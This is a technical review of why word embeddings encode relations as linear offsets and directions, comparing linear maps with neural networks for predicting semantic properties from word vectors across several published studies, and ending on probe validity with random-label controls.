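The offset from "queen" to "king" therefore equals the offset from "woman" to "man" exactly when these ratios agree for every neighbour c, provided the neighbour vectors span the space. Pennington and colleagues suggested this when they introduced GloVe, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves it for a perfectly fitted skip-gram model. It is plausible that the ratios roughly agree. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (Lee, 2015) explains that both are close to 1 for neighbours such as "sleep" and "food" and depart from 1 for gendered neighbours such as "dress" and "he".

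Allen and Hospedales derived the agreement from paraphrase in a 2019 paper that became a chapter of Allen (2022), *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. One set of words paraphrases another if similar words occur around both. Suppose that "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together. If these two words occur independently of each other, both in general and near any given neighbour c, then by Bayes' rule

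p(c|man, royal) / p(c) = [ p(c|man) / p(c) ] · [ p(c|royal) / p(c) ]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI values of "king" are those of "man" plus those of "royal". If "queen" likewise paraphrases "woman" and "royal", then "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman". The proof includes error terms because words are never fully independent. In *What the Vec?*, Allen, Balažević and Hospedales also show that the possible lists of PMI values form a curved surface, and that the sum of two points on it usually lies off the surface. PMI alone therefore does not guarantee additive structure, which comes from particular relations between words.

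Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe conditions under which the structure is exact. They treat a word as a list of d attributes, such as royal or not royal, each with the value 1 or −1, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The probabilities then multiply over attributes, so their logarithms add. For one attribute with the values a and b in two words, the contribution to the PMI can always be written as

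δ + η(a + b) + γab

because a symmetric table for two binary values has only three different entries. If one factorises the whole PMI table into vectors, each word's vector is a constant plus a fixed vector for every attribute, added or subtracted according to its value. Changing an attribute moves any word by the same offset.

In this model, as long as the attributes' vectors are linearly independent, a weighted sum plus a constant recovers the value of each attribute, so every attribute corresponds to a half-space, as do many combinations of attributes. For example, if a₁ is royal and a₂ is female, the score a₁ + a₂ − 1 is positive only for words that are both. But no linear score can pick out the words with exactly one of two attributes, because the members and the outsiders have the same midpoint, as they do for "dangerous" in the toy vocabulary.

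If one factorises the raw ratios p(i, j) / p(i)p(j) instead of their logarithms, the first dimensions still encode single attributes, but later ones encode products such as a₁a₂. This product is −1 when a word has exactly one of the two attributes, so a linear score could recognise that concept. But the same dimensions interfere with analogies, and on Wikipedia text Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors from the raw ratios. Deleting the co-occurrences of the pairs being tested, such as "king" with "queen", hardly lowered analogy accuracy, because each attribute's direction depends on all the words that have it.

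Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge two limits: attributes that form hierarchies, and ambiguous words such as "bank". The probability of finding a given neighbour near an ambiguous word is an average over the word's senses, but the logarithm of that probability is not the average of the senses' logarithms. Suppose that "loan" is 20 times as likely as usual near the money sense and half as likely near the river sense, and that both senses are equally common. The PMI of "bank" and "loan" is then ln 10.25 = 2.33, whereas the average of the senses' PMI values is 1.15. A vector fitted to PMI should therefore preserve each sense's strong associations better than a plain average of the senses would.

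### Non-linear training and analogies

If the dot product in the training objective is responsible for the offsets, replacing it should damage them. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, tested this with the version of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours. Normally the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the neighbours' numbers. They let each weight take one value when the number it multiplies is below a certain point and another when it is above, so the response to each number became a line with a bend. They trained the original and modified models on 17 million words of Wikipedia.

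| Dimensions | Linear, % of analogies correct | Non-linear, % of analogies correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4 | 43.0 |
| 200 | 53.2 | 40.7 |
| 400 | 50.8 | 32.4 |

The non-linearity doubles the number of parameters per word, but this does not explain the lower score. The non-linear version with 200 dimensions has about as many parameters as the linear one with 400, and it still scores ten points lower. However, the test detects only constant offsets, and the non-linear vectors may encode the same relations in a form that subtraction and addition do not reveal. The experiment therefore supports the link between linear training and offsets, but it does not show that the non-linear vectors contain less information.

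In a related comparison on the same text, Allen and colleagues tested word2vec's loss against a squared-error loss. Word2vec trains its dot products to approximate PMI, but its loss passes them through σ, which makes the step from PMI values to word vectors non-linear. The squared-error loss makes this step linear. With it, analogy accuracy rose from 28.3 to 42.5 per cent, and correlation with human judgments of similarity rose from 0.703 to 0.791. Allen and colleagues attribute the gains to the linear projection, but their loss also drops word2vec's extra weight on frequent pairs, which could account for part of the improvement.

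### Relations that one offset misses

Analogies between countries and their currencies are a well-known failure. Ethayarajh and colleagues solved 95.4 per cent of the analogies between common countries and their capitals by vector arithmetic, but only 9.2 per cent of those with currencies. They relate such differences to the quantity

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which has the same form as the logarithm of the representativeness score behind NVC's labels. Under idealised conditions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls at a constant rate as their csPMI rises. A single offset places every country at the same distance from its currency, so all the pairs would need the same csPMI. Its variance was 0.35 for common capitals and 4.0 for currencies, and over 14 relations its correlation with accuracy was −0.70.

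The currencies probably do poorly partly because they rarely occur with their countries. A country and its currency occur together a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with over 3,400 times for the common capitals, and vectors fit rare pairs less accurately. The currencies' 9.2 per cent result is therefore weak evidence that the relation itself is non-linear.

Some relations cannot have a single exact offset, even if the embeddings are trained on unlimited text. For example, Argentina and Chile both use the peso. If adding the same vector to "Argentina" and to "Chile" gave "peso", the vectors for the two countries would be identical. The problem is worse for the relation between a word and its category, or hypernym. A single offset from both "chair" and "sofa" to "furniture" would make "chair" and "sofa" the same point.

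A category can have a good linear score even if no offset leads to its name, because the score only has to separate members from non-members. Lee took lists of more than 50 words from one category and repeatedly computed the leading direction of a random part of the list. Each time, all the remaining words had positive dot products with that direction. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test included no words from outside the category, and a component common to the whole vocabulary would produce the same result.

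A relation between words can also be represented by a matrix instead of an offset. In *Rotate King to get Queen*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the offsets of a relation's word pairs, then looked for a matrix that has nearly the same effect as adding this average. One version required an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect vectors, and the other allowed any matrix. Here are the results for four relations and the average over all 14.

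| Relation | Average offset, % correct | Orthogonal matrix, % correct | Any matrix, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| country and currency | 26.7 | 30.0 | 46.7 |
| opposites | 51.7 | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| plural verbs | 80.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| city and state | 92.6 | 52.9 | 89.7 |
| all 14 relations | 78.2 | 76.1 | 79.8 |

Orthogonal matrices beat the average offset in four of the 14 relations, but by very little. The currency test has 30 pairs, so the difference between 26.7 and 30.0 per cent is one pair, and the difference for plural verbs is three. Ethayarajh also tested each relation on the same pairs that supplied the offset. The better result for unrestricted matrices on currencies, 14 pairs against 8, deserves more attention. It is surprising, since the matrix was only meant to imitate the offset. A matrix can do this to the extent that some weighted sum u · x is close to 1 for all words, because

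(I + buᵀ)x = x + b(u · x) ≈ x + b

where b is the offset and I the identity matrix. For words where u · x is not 1, the matrix moves the vector by a larger or smaller amount, and this flexibility may help when one fixed step is too rigid.

Even a single matrix was not enough for hypernyms. In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings* (2014), Fu and colleagues reported that the offset from a word to its hypernym varies with the kind of word. They grouped Chinese word pairs by their offsets and fitted a separate matrix to each group. Each matrix is linear, but the whole method is not, because the choice of matrix depends on the vectors. A ReLU network is similar. Wherever the same units are active, its output before any final σ is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and the weights change when a unit switches on or off. The network learns the boundaries between its linear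 pieces during training, whereas Fu and colleagues set theirs beforehand by clustering.

Different relations thus seem to need different maps. Allen found support for this in models that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". He derived the geometric pattern to expect for each type of relation. Models predicted facts involving a relation better when their representation of it matched this pattern more closely.

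### Directions, polytopes and circles in language models

Many researchers who study large language models work with a broader version of the same idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* that the hypothesis would explain why linear classifiers can often detect a concept in these vectors, and why adding a concept's direction to them can steer the model's output towards that concept.

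A direction suits a property that words have to varying degrees, but many concepts have several distinct values. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and colleagues extended the hypothesis to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They represent each value, such as mammal, bird or fish, by a vector, and the category by the polytope with these vectors as its corners, which is a triangle when there are three. They also argue that the direction from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the vector for "animal", and they report support for this geometry in Gemma and Llama 3 for over 900 concepts from WordNet.

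The polytopes are compatible with linear scores. A line can separate each corner of a triangle from the other two, so one linear score per value can tell mammals, birds and fish apart. The triangular shape is not much evidence, because any three points not on one line form a triangle. The right angles are more informative, although unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

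In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues report features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and so do the months. No single direction can represent this arrangement, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday. Yet linear scores can still recognise each day. If seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a score that points towards Monday is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the rest, so any threshold between 0.62 and 1 isolates Monday. A linear score can also isolate the weekend or any other run of consecutive days, but not "Monday, Wednesday and Friday", because a straight line cuts a circle into two unbroken arcs. If the days lay on a straight line instead, no linear score could isolate any day except the first and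 the last. Similarly, according to Cowley and colleagues, Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend one-dimensional concepts such as years through several dimensions so that later layers can read more functions of them linearly.

Cowley and colleagues asked whether related concepts from distant domains share a direction. They compared 18 expressions for states of water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with temperatures in degrees Celsius. For each expression and temperature, they averaged the internal vectors of a small Gemma model over texts that express the concept and subtracted the average over texts that don't. They then computed "moves" within each domain, such as the difference between "boiling water" and "icy water", and the matching difference between 100 and 1 °C.

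Matching moves were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07. But the similarities among the water moves had a pattern like that among the Celsius moves, with a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for randomly relabelled words. Three metaphors also showed this resemblance, for example between words for arguments and words for war. The resemblance was not clear for analogies between professions, such as doctor and patient with lawyer and client, where only two of ten comparisons were better than chance. Two larger models gave similar results.

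A linear temperature score learned from words for water may therefore not transfer to degrees. If the weights point along a water move, the matching Celsius move raises the score by only about 7 per cent of the move's length. A linear score trained on both domains could still work, because the two directions are nearly at right angles and a sum of their weights responds to both. The internal vectors of a language model differ from word2vec's, and Cowley and colleagues did not test a temperature score of either kind.

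## Linear and non-linear maps compared on the same data

To measure what hidden layers contribute, researchers have to train a linear map and a network on the same vectors and labels, then test both on words left out of the training data. Schwarzenberg and colleagues did not train a linear map alongside NVC, but other researchers have made the comparison with other labels. The network scores higher more often than the linear map does, usually by a few hundredths, and part of its lead comes from how the researchers set up the linear map.

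### Properties that people list

Psychologists collect feature norms by asking people to describe things. For the CSLB norms, 30 people listed properties of each of 638 mostly concrete concepts, with prompts such as "is", "has" and "made of". The published norms include every property that at least two people listed for a concept.

In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) used these properties as labels for Google's word2vec vectors, which NVC also uses. For each property with at least 20 concepts, they trained a logistic regression with 301 parameters and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and about 30,000 parameters. They left out one word at a time, trained on the rest and predicted the label of the word left out.

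They expected the network to do better because, in their view, logistic regression can react only to individual dimensions, while a network can learn from patterns of dimensions. This isn't quite right. Logistic regression computes

log [ p / (1 − p) ] = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₃₀₀x₃₀₀ + b

where p is the probability that the word has the property. It uses all 300 numbers at once and can learn a pattern such as "high in dimension 12 and low in dimension 57". Like any weighted sum, it cannot learn an interaction, in which the effect of one number depends on others, whereas the network can.

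Sommerauer and Fokkens also tried a nearest-neighbour method. It averages the vectors of the training words that have a property, then labels the n words closest to that average as having the property. They report the best n for each property, from 100 to 1,000. The table gives F1 scores for some of the 47 properties they list, and the last row gives my averages over all 47.

| Property | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Network |
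|---|---|---|---|
| is strong | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| is made of glass | 0.29 | 0 | 0.28 |
| has pips or seeds | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| is dangerous | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| is a tool | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| makes music | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| average of 47 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The network leads logistic regression by 0.08 on average. It does better on 38 properties and worse on four.

Much of this lead probably has nothing to do with interactions and may instead come from the software's default settings. Logistic regression scored 0 for "made of glass", "yellow" and "soft", meaning that it correctly identified none of the things with these properties. If 20 of 638 concepts have a property, a classifier with no information about a word gives it a probability of 3 per cent. To count as a yes, the probability must reach 50 per cent, which requires the sum in the formula to rise by 3.4.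 The default settings penalise large weights far more heavily in logistic regression than in the network, and small weights may never raise the sum that much. Logistic regression could therefore score 0 for "yellow" even if it gave every yellow thing a higher probability than anything else.

The nearest-neighbour results support this explanation. Once all vectors have length 1, closeness to an average vector is a weighted sum, so this method is linear too, but with a threshold chosen for each property. It beat logistic regression on 17 of the 47 properties. One of them was "has pips or seeds", where the network had its largest lead over logistic regression but did slightly worse than the neighbours. Taking the better of the two linear scores for each property raises the linear average to 0.54 and cuts the network's lead to 0.03. (This flatters the linear side a little, since it picks the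 winner after the fact.)

### Verified negatives

The labels in this experiment were also unreliable. People list only what seems worth mentioning, so "falcon" has the property "is a bird" but not "is an animal", and the classifiers had to learn that falcons are not animals. Sommerauer and Fokkens built cleaner sets for 11 properties. They inferred some labels by logic, for example that food has no wheels, and collected others by asking people online whether a property applies to a word. They kept only the clear cases. Because a network's results depend on its random starting values, they report two runs.

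| Property | Words with it | Words without it | Logistic regression | Network, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is yellow | 24 | 68 | 0.47 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| is red | 29 | 80 | 0.51 | 0.54, 0.52 |
| is black | 42 | 89 | 0.75 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| is made of wood | 87 | 282 | 0.84 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| kills | 101 | 69 | 0.83 | 0.86, 0.82 |
| is dangerous | 177 | 104 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.87 |
| is used in cooking | 142 | 61 | 0.98 | 0.98, 0.98 |

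Over all 14 test sets, the network's average lead is 0.02, and without "yellow" it is less than 0.01. Even the result for "yellow" depends on a few words. For example, finding 8 of the 24 yellow things with two false alarms gives an F1 of 0.47, while finding 14 with six false alarms gives 0.64.

Better negatives may be only part of the reason the lead shrank. The cleaner sets cover different properties and are more balanced, which makes the 50 per cent threshold less of an obstacle. On the five properties given the same kind of test in both experiments, the lead fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

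In the toy vocabulary, no weighted sum could pick out both "wolf" and "rifle". Real dangerous things are just as mixed, including weapons, animals, drugs and diseases, yet logistic regression identifies them as well as the network does. Both score 0.88, which is less impressive than it looks because answering yes for every word would give 0.77. But they also tie, at 0.86, on a smaller set labelled only by online judges, who had rated many harmless words close to the dangerous ones. The methods differ on individual words, such as "dengue virus", which only the network correctly classified as something that kills, and "allergy", which only logistic regression recognised as dangerous.

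The network did not help with ambiguous words either. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained the classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on a set that included words such as "chicken" and "rabbit", which can name both. Logistic regression and both runs of the network scored 0.36 for food and 0.88 for animals, and all of them recognised only a word's dominant sense.

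### Ratings of 65 attributes

The Binder norms, published by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues in 2016, contain ratings instead of lists. They cover 535 words (434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives) and 65 attributes based on functional divisions of the brain, from colour and smell to sadness and social interaction. Each word is rated from 0 to 6 on how relevant each attribute is to it. A high rating for colour means that colour matters to the concept, but does not identify the colour.

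*A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (Utsumi, 2018) predicts these ratings from six sets of 300-dimensional vectors. Skip-gram, GloVe and count-based vectors were each built from Wikipedia and from COCA, a corpus of contemporary American English. The count-based vectors compress a table of PMI values after setting the negative ones to zero. The linear map multiplies a word vector by a 300 × 65 matrix, and the non-linear map is a network with one hidden layer of 150 units. Utsumi trained each map on 534 words and predicted the ratings of the remaining one, repeating this for every word. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and actual ratings, averaged over the 65 attributes.

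| Vectors | Text | Linear map | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | Wikipedia | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| skip-gram | COCA | 0.598 | 0.634 |
| GloVe | Wikipedia | 0.450 | 0.522 |
| GloVe | COCA | 0.494 | 0.554 |
| count-based | Wikipedia | 0.429 | 0.483 |
| count-based | COCA | 0.454 | 0.440 |

The network outperforms the linear map in five of six cases, and its average lead across all six is 0.04. Utsumi does not report repeated runs, so the one exception could be due to chance. The choice of vectors matters more than the choice of map, since the linear map on skip-gram vectors from COCA beats the network on all the GloVe and count-based vectors. Both maps predicted social and cognitive attributes well and many sensory and emotional ones less well.

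The linear map may have been weaker than it needed to be. As Utsumi defines it, it has no constant, so its weights must also reproduce each attribute's average rating. The description mentions no penalty on large weights either, although 300 weights are a lot to estimate from 534 words. Suppose that the true relation is linear, apart from noise with variance σ², and that the vectors' numbers are normally distributed with mean zero. The exact least-squares solution then has an expected squared error on a new word of

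σ² · [ 1 + 300 / (534 − 300 − 1) ] ≈ 2.3 σ²

More than half of this error comes from fitting the noise in the training ratings. Utsumi trained the map step by step, which may stop short of the exact solution, so the damage may have been smaller. A penalty would reduce it, and might reduce the network's lead as well. (The network can also overfit, of course.)

The network may also benefit from sharing information between attributes. All 65 outputs use the same hidden units, so ratings for "happy" can help it learn to predict "pleasant", whereas ordinary least squares fits each attribute separately. Linear methods such as partial least squares can also share information, by first compressing the vectors to a few directions that matter for many attributes. Utsumi did not include such a method, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of non-linearity.

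Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Investigating Inner Properties of Multimodal Representation and Semantic Compositionality*, came to the opposite conclusion with the same norms. They fitted maps from text-based and image-based vectors on 90 per cent of the nouns and adjectives and tuned them on the rest. They report in a footnote that the linear map worked better than the non-linear ones, but they give no scores.

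### A deeper network and changes of meaning

A much larger network also did worse than a linear map on the Binder norms. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (Oda, Takamura and colleagues, 2026) aims to describe how words change meaning over time. They used BERT, a language model that produces a different vector for a word in each sentence, and averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in a historical corpus of American English. Their network has four hidden layers of 300, 200, 100 and 50 units. Both maps end with a function that compresses the output into the range 0 to 6, which does not change the order of the linear map's scores.

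Oda and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the 535 words and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this ten times. With text from 1910 to 2010, the mean squared error was 0.571 for the linear map and 0.645 for the network. With text from 1960 to 2010, the errors were 0.569 for the linear map and 0.689 for the network. All four figures somewhat understate the error, because they are based on the lowest test error reached during training.

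This result is better evidence about the size of the network than about non-linearity. The network has about 320,000 parameters but was trained on only some 480 words. It also has to compute 65 ratings from a last hidden layer of only 50 units. A smaller network might have done better, but Oda and colleagues took the layer sizes from earlier work.

The difference between the maps was larger in detecting changes of meaning. Each map converted every occurrence of 37 English words to the 65 ratings, and a word's change was measured as the average distance between its occurrences from 1810–1860 and those from 1960–2010. With cosine distance and training on text from 1960 to 2010, the linear map had a rank correlation of 0.667 with human judgments of change, compared with 0.442 for the network. The linear map also had the higher correlation in the other five combinations of training period and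 distance measure. BERT's own vectors, without any map, reached 0.645. With only 37 words, the difference between 0.645 and 0.667 is too small to be good evidence that the linear map improved on them.

One likely reason is that the maps were trained on average vectors but then used to score single occurrences. Apart from the final squashing step, a linear map's score for a word's average vector is the average of its scores for the word's single occurrences, so if it rates the average vector correctly, its ratings for the occurrences are correct on average. A network can fit the average vectors and still give ratings for the single occurrences that are wrong on average. Oda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

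### Classes of Wikipedia names

All the training sets described so far had fewer than 650 words. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, trained on 44,250 words and tested on another 44,250. They took their labels from links in Wikipedia. If one sentence links "apple" to the fruit and another links it to the company, "apple" belongs to both "food" and "organization". There are 34 classes. Half of the words belong to more than one, and the average is 1.75 classes per word.

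They trained word vectors on the linked text with skip-gram and with structured skip-gram, a variant that takes word order into account. They then trained a logistic regression and a network for each class, but do not state how many hidden units the network had. The table gives F1 over all classes. Random guesses based on class frequency scored 0.273.

| Dimensions | Skip-gram, logistic regression | Skip-gram, network | Structured skip-gram, logistic regression | Structured skip-gram, network |
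|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.737 | 0.785 |
| 200 | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.754 | 0.793 |
| 300 | 0.745 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.797 |
| 400 | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.790 |

This is better evidence for non-linear boundaries than the smaller studies provide. With 300 dimensions, a logistic regression has almost 150 training words per weight, so overfitting is unlikely to explain its lower score. The network's lead also shrinks with more dimensions, from 0.050 to 0.039 for skip-gram and from 0.048 to 0.028 for structured skip-gram. This fits the geometric argument that extra dimensions make scattered clusters easier to separate with a flat boundary.

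Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that linear classifiers are insufficient for studying the meaning of word vectors, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of about four points. They also say a second experiment, with 13,000 training words, confirms the ranking of the classifiers, but the scores barely support this. For their structured skip-gram vectors, logistic regression scored 0.711 and the network 0.715. On public fastText vectors, logistic regression was slightly ahead, 0.699 to 0.697.

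Rare senses seem to account for part of the network's advantage. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a separate skip-gram vector for each class of a word, such as "apple" as a food and "apple" as an organization, and summed each word's vectors in two ways. On the same words and labels, with 300 dimensions, the network's lead was 0.053 when they weighted each vector by the frequency of its sense and 0.032 when they weighted all senses equally. A rare sense contributes little to a frequency-weighted sum, so a linear score for its class may stay below the threshold, as with the river sense of "bank". The network may be better at detecting these small contributions.

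They also tried to predict from a word's vector whether it has more than one class. Logistic regression classified 77.9 per cent of the words correctly, against 81.2 per cent for the network and 64.8 per cent for a classifier given only the word's frequency. Logistic regression did this well without hidden layers, which could first decide on each class and then count the positive decisions. On another dataset, the network scored 2.3 points higher than logistic regression when all vectors had length 1, but only 0.7 points higher when they kept their original lengths.

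### Predicting properties from similar words

Label propagation is non-linear even though it has no hidden layers. It predicts a word's properties from those of its nearest neighbours and repeats this until the predictions settle, so properties can spread through unlabelled words. Moving a word's vector can change which words are its neighbours, so a property's score is not a fixed weighted sum of the vector's numbers.

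Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, compared label propagation with support vector machines and partial least squares on 500-dimensional count-based vectors. They tuned each method on words set aside for tuning and tested it by tenfold cross-validation. They ran the support vector machines and partial least squares both in standard form and with a cosine kernel, which compares words by cosine instead of dot product. Kernels often make a method non-linear, but this one does so only by scaling each vector to length 1. The score is a weighted sum of cosines, and each cosine is linear once the vector has been scaled, as in NVC's baseline. I therefore count both forms as linear in the table below.

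The labels came from two sets of feature norms and two resources made by experts. The General Inquirer sorts words by sentiment and social significance, and WordNet sorts them into a hierarchy of categories. The scores are mean average precision, which is high when a word's correct properties rank above the others.

| Labels | Words | Best linear method | Best label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
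| McRae norms | 491 | 0.353 | 0.361 |
| Vinson–Vigliocco norms | 446 | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| General Inquirer | 8,488 | 0.581 | 0.547 |
| WordNet | 4,161 | 0.514 | 0.470 |

Label propagation does better than the linear methods on both sets of norms but worse on both expert-made resources. Rosenfeld and Erk attribute this to the negative examples. The McRae norms list tails for squirrels and zebras but not for tigers, because too few people mentioned a tiger's tail. A linear method treats this omission as evidence that tigers don't have tails, while label propagation can infer the missing property from similar animals. In the expert-made resources, a missing category usually means that the word does not belong to it. The explanation is plausible, but the expert-made resources also contain about ten times as many words as the norms, which could favour the linear methods too.

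In Rosenfeld and Erk's comparison, label propagation ranked a word's properties by strength best on all four datasets. On WordNet, its rank correlation was 0.313, and no linear method exceeded 0.070. However, label propagation also used about 4,000 unlabeled words that the linear methods did not use, so its lead does not measure the benefit of non-linearity alone.

Sometimes the scaling of the vectors mattered more than the choice between linear and non-linear methods. On the Vinson–Vigliocco norms, the cosine kernel raised the support vector machine's precision from 0.267 to 0.361, a larger gain than the network's average lead in any other study. On the General Inquirer, the same kernel lowered precision from 0.579 to 0.545.

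### When a non-linear map gains more

A network should gain more from extra training words than a linear model, because the linear model's few hundred weights reach their limit early while a network can keep learning finer boundaries. The results of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues point that way. With 300-dimensional structured skip-gram vectors, the network led by 0.037 on the full data and by 0.004 on the smaller set. But the smaller set also contained different words, with more classes each, and none of these studies varied only the number of training words. The number of examples per concept may also matter. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues had about 2,300 training words per class on average, whereas NVC's concepts average 184 instances.

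Tuning may narrow the gap in scores between linear and non-linear maps. The largest average lead for a network over a linear map came from a study that used default settings, and the clearest shortfall came from one that used a large network with fixed layer sizes, but the two studies also used different vectors and labels. High scores from oversized maps need caution because *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes excess parameters as a major source of misleadingly high scores in this kind of work.

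The network's advantage also seems to depend on how diverse a concept's members are. In the first experiment by Sommerauer and Fokkens, the words for 21 of the 47 properties have an average pairwise cosine of 0.25 or less. For these diverse properties, the network's lead over logistic regression averages 0.13, compared with 0.04 for the other 26. Against the better of the two linear scores, its lead is 0.07 for the diverse properties and zero for the others. These results are consistent with scattered concepts more often needing a curved or broken boundary. Diversity alone does not guarantee a gain, though, because "dangerous" is equally diverse in the verified data and shows none.

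In two studies, non-linear methods show larger gains over linear ones when the negative examples are unverified, although the datasets also differ in balance or size. These gains may not always mean that the method describes words better. If the norms don't list falcons as animals, a network that learns to exclude falcons scores higher but describes the word less accurately, because it has learned which properties people tend to mention.

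The network's gain also varies with the embedding. In Utsumi's comparison, the network gained 0.06 to 0.07 on GloVe vectors and about 0.03 to 0.04 on skip-gram vectors. On the smaller dataset of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, it gained 0.018 on GloVe and 0.004 on structured skip-gram. Neither study explains why the network gains more on GloVe. In the second study, the difference could also come from the training text, because the public GloVe vectors were trained on a different and much larger corpus than the structured skip-gram vectors.

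## Whether predicting a concept shows that the vectors encode it

The comparisons between linear maps and networks treat a high score on unseen words as evidence that the vectors contain the concept, but a map also learns from its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raise this problem for probes, which are models trained to find out what vectors contain. They ask whether a probe does well because the vectors encode the property or because the probe has "just learned the task".

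Word vectors are especially open to this objection because a vector almost always identifies a single word. Even if the vectors were random numbers, a flexible enough map could memorise the label of each training word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" for the vector of "walk" without using any information about the word's role in a sentence. A network with many hidden units can memorise more labels than a weighted sum can.

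A dictionary has no entries for new words, so testing on unseen words rules out this extreme case. But the scores can still be misleading, as Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) found in *Prediction is not Explanation* when they tried to predict nonsensical properties.

### Partial least squares against a small network

They used the rows of BERT's embedding matrix, which have 768 numbers each and do not depend on the sentence. For words made of several tokens, they averaged the rows. They used these vectors to predict the McRae norms (2,526 properties of 541 nouns), the larger Buchanan norms (3,981 properties of 4,436 words) and 62 of the Binder attributes.

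Their linear method was partial least squares regression (PLSR), which reduces each vector to a few numbers before predicting anything. Let X be the matrix of word vectors and Y the matrix of properties, with one row per word and each column shifted to have mean zero. PLSR looks for a direction u in the vector space and a direction v among the properties that maximise

uᵀXᵀYv, with |u| = |v| = 1

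This quantity is proportional to the covariance between the words' positions along u and along v. For example, u might run from tools to animals, because many properties, such as "has legs" and "has a handle", differ between the two. PLSR then subtracts from X what the positions along u explain, finds the next direction in what remains, and repeats this until it has k directions. It predicts every property from the k positions by ordinary regression. The score for each property is still a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers plus a constant, but the weights have much less freedom to fit noise.

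The network had one hidden layer of k tanh units, each of which outputs a number between −1 and 1. With linear units, it would be a reduced-rank regression, which is a linear map that passes its input through k numbers. Tanh is nearly linear for small inputs (tanh 0.2 is 0.197), so the network may behave much like a linear map.

The table gives the results of tenfold cross-validation. F1 compares a word's ten highest-scoring properties with those in the norms.

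| Norms | Measure | k | PLSR | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | F1 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Buchanan | F1 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Binder | rank correlation | 20 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Earlier studies had mostly preferred PLSR. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute its apparent advantage to poor tuning, since those studies often set k, the number of directions, between 50 and 300. On the McRae norms, raising PLSR's k from 25 to 300 lifted F1 on the training words from 0.33 to 0.79 but left it almost unchanged on the test words, at 0.24, while the squared error on the test words rose from 0.67 to 0.93. They therefore chose k by squared error. F1 would sometimes have favoured a different k. On the Buchanan norms, PLSR's test F1 was higher with 300 directions (0.21) than with the 80 chosen by squared error.

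They conclude that the network and PLSR are essentially equivalent. That is fair for F1, but on the Binder norms the network's squared error was 0.99, compared with 0.86 for PLSR. The conclusion also shouldn't be extended to NVC, which has more layers and far more training words than their network. Their network had 20 to 80 hidden units and, for two of the three norms, about 500 training words.

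### Random and nonsensical properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues then repeated the PLSR predictions with altered norms. In one control, they filled the whole table of norms with random numbers. In another, they gave each word as many properties as it had before, but chose them at random. In a third, they set the value for each word and property to the difference in length between their names. They also predicted the real norms from themselves, to see how well the method does when the input contains everything it has to predict.

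| What PLSR had to predict | McRae, F1 | Buchanan, F1 | Binder, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| random properties | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| differences in name length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| real norms, from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The F1 of 0.10 for random properties is surprisingly high. The average noun in the McRae norms has 13.4 properties. If all 2,526 properties were equally likely, ten guesses would contain 0.05 correct ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. The random assignment probably kept common properties common, so a map could predict the ten most common properties for every word, whatever its vector, and often be right. The right baseline for the real score of 0.25 is therefore 0.10 rather than 0.005, and more than half of the score is above that baseline.

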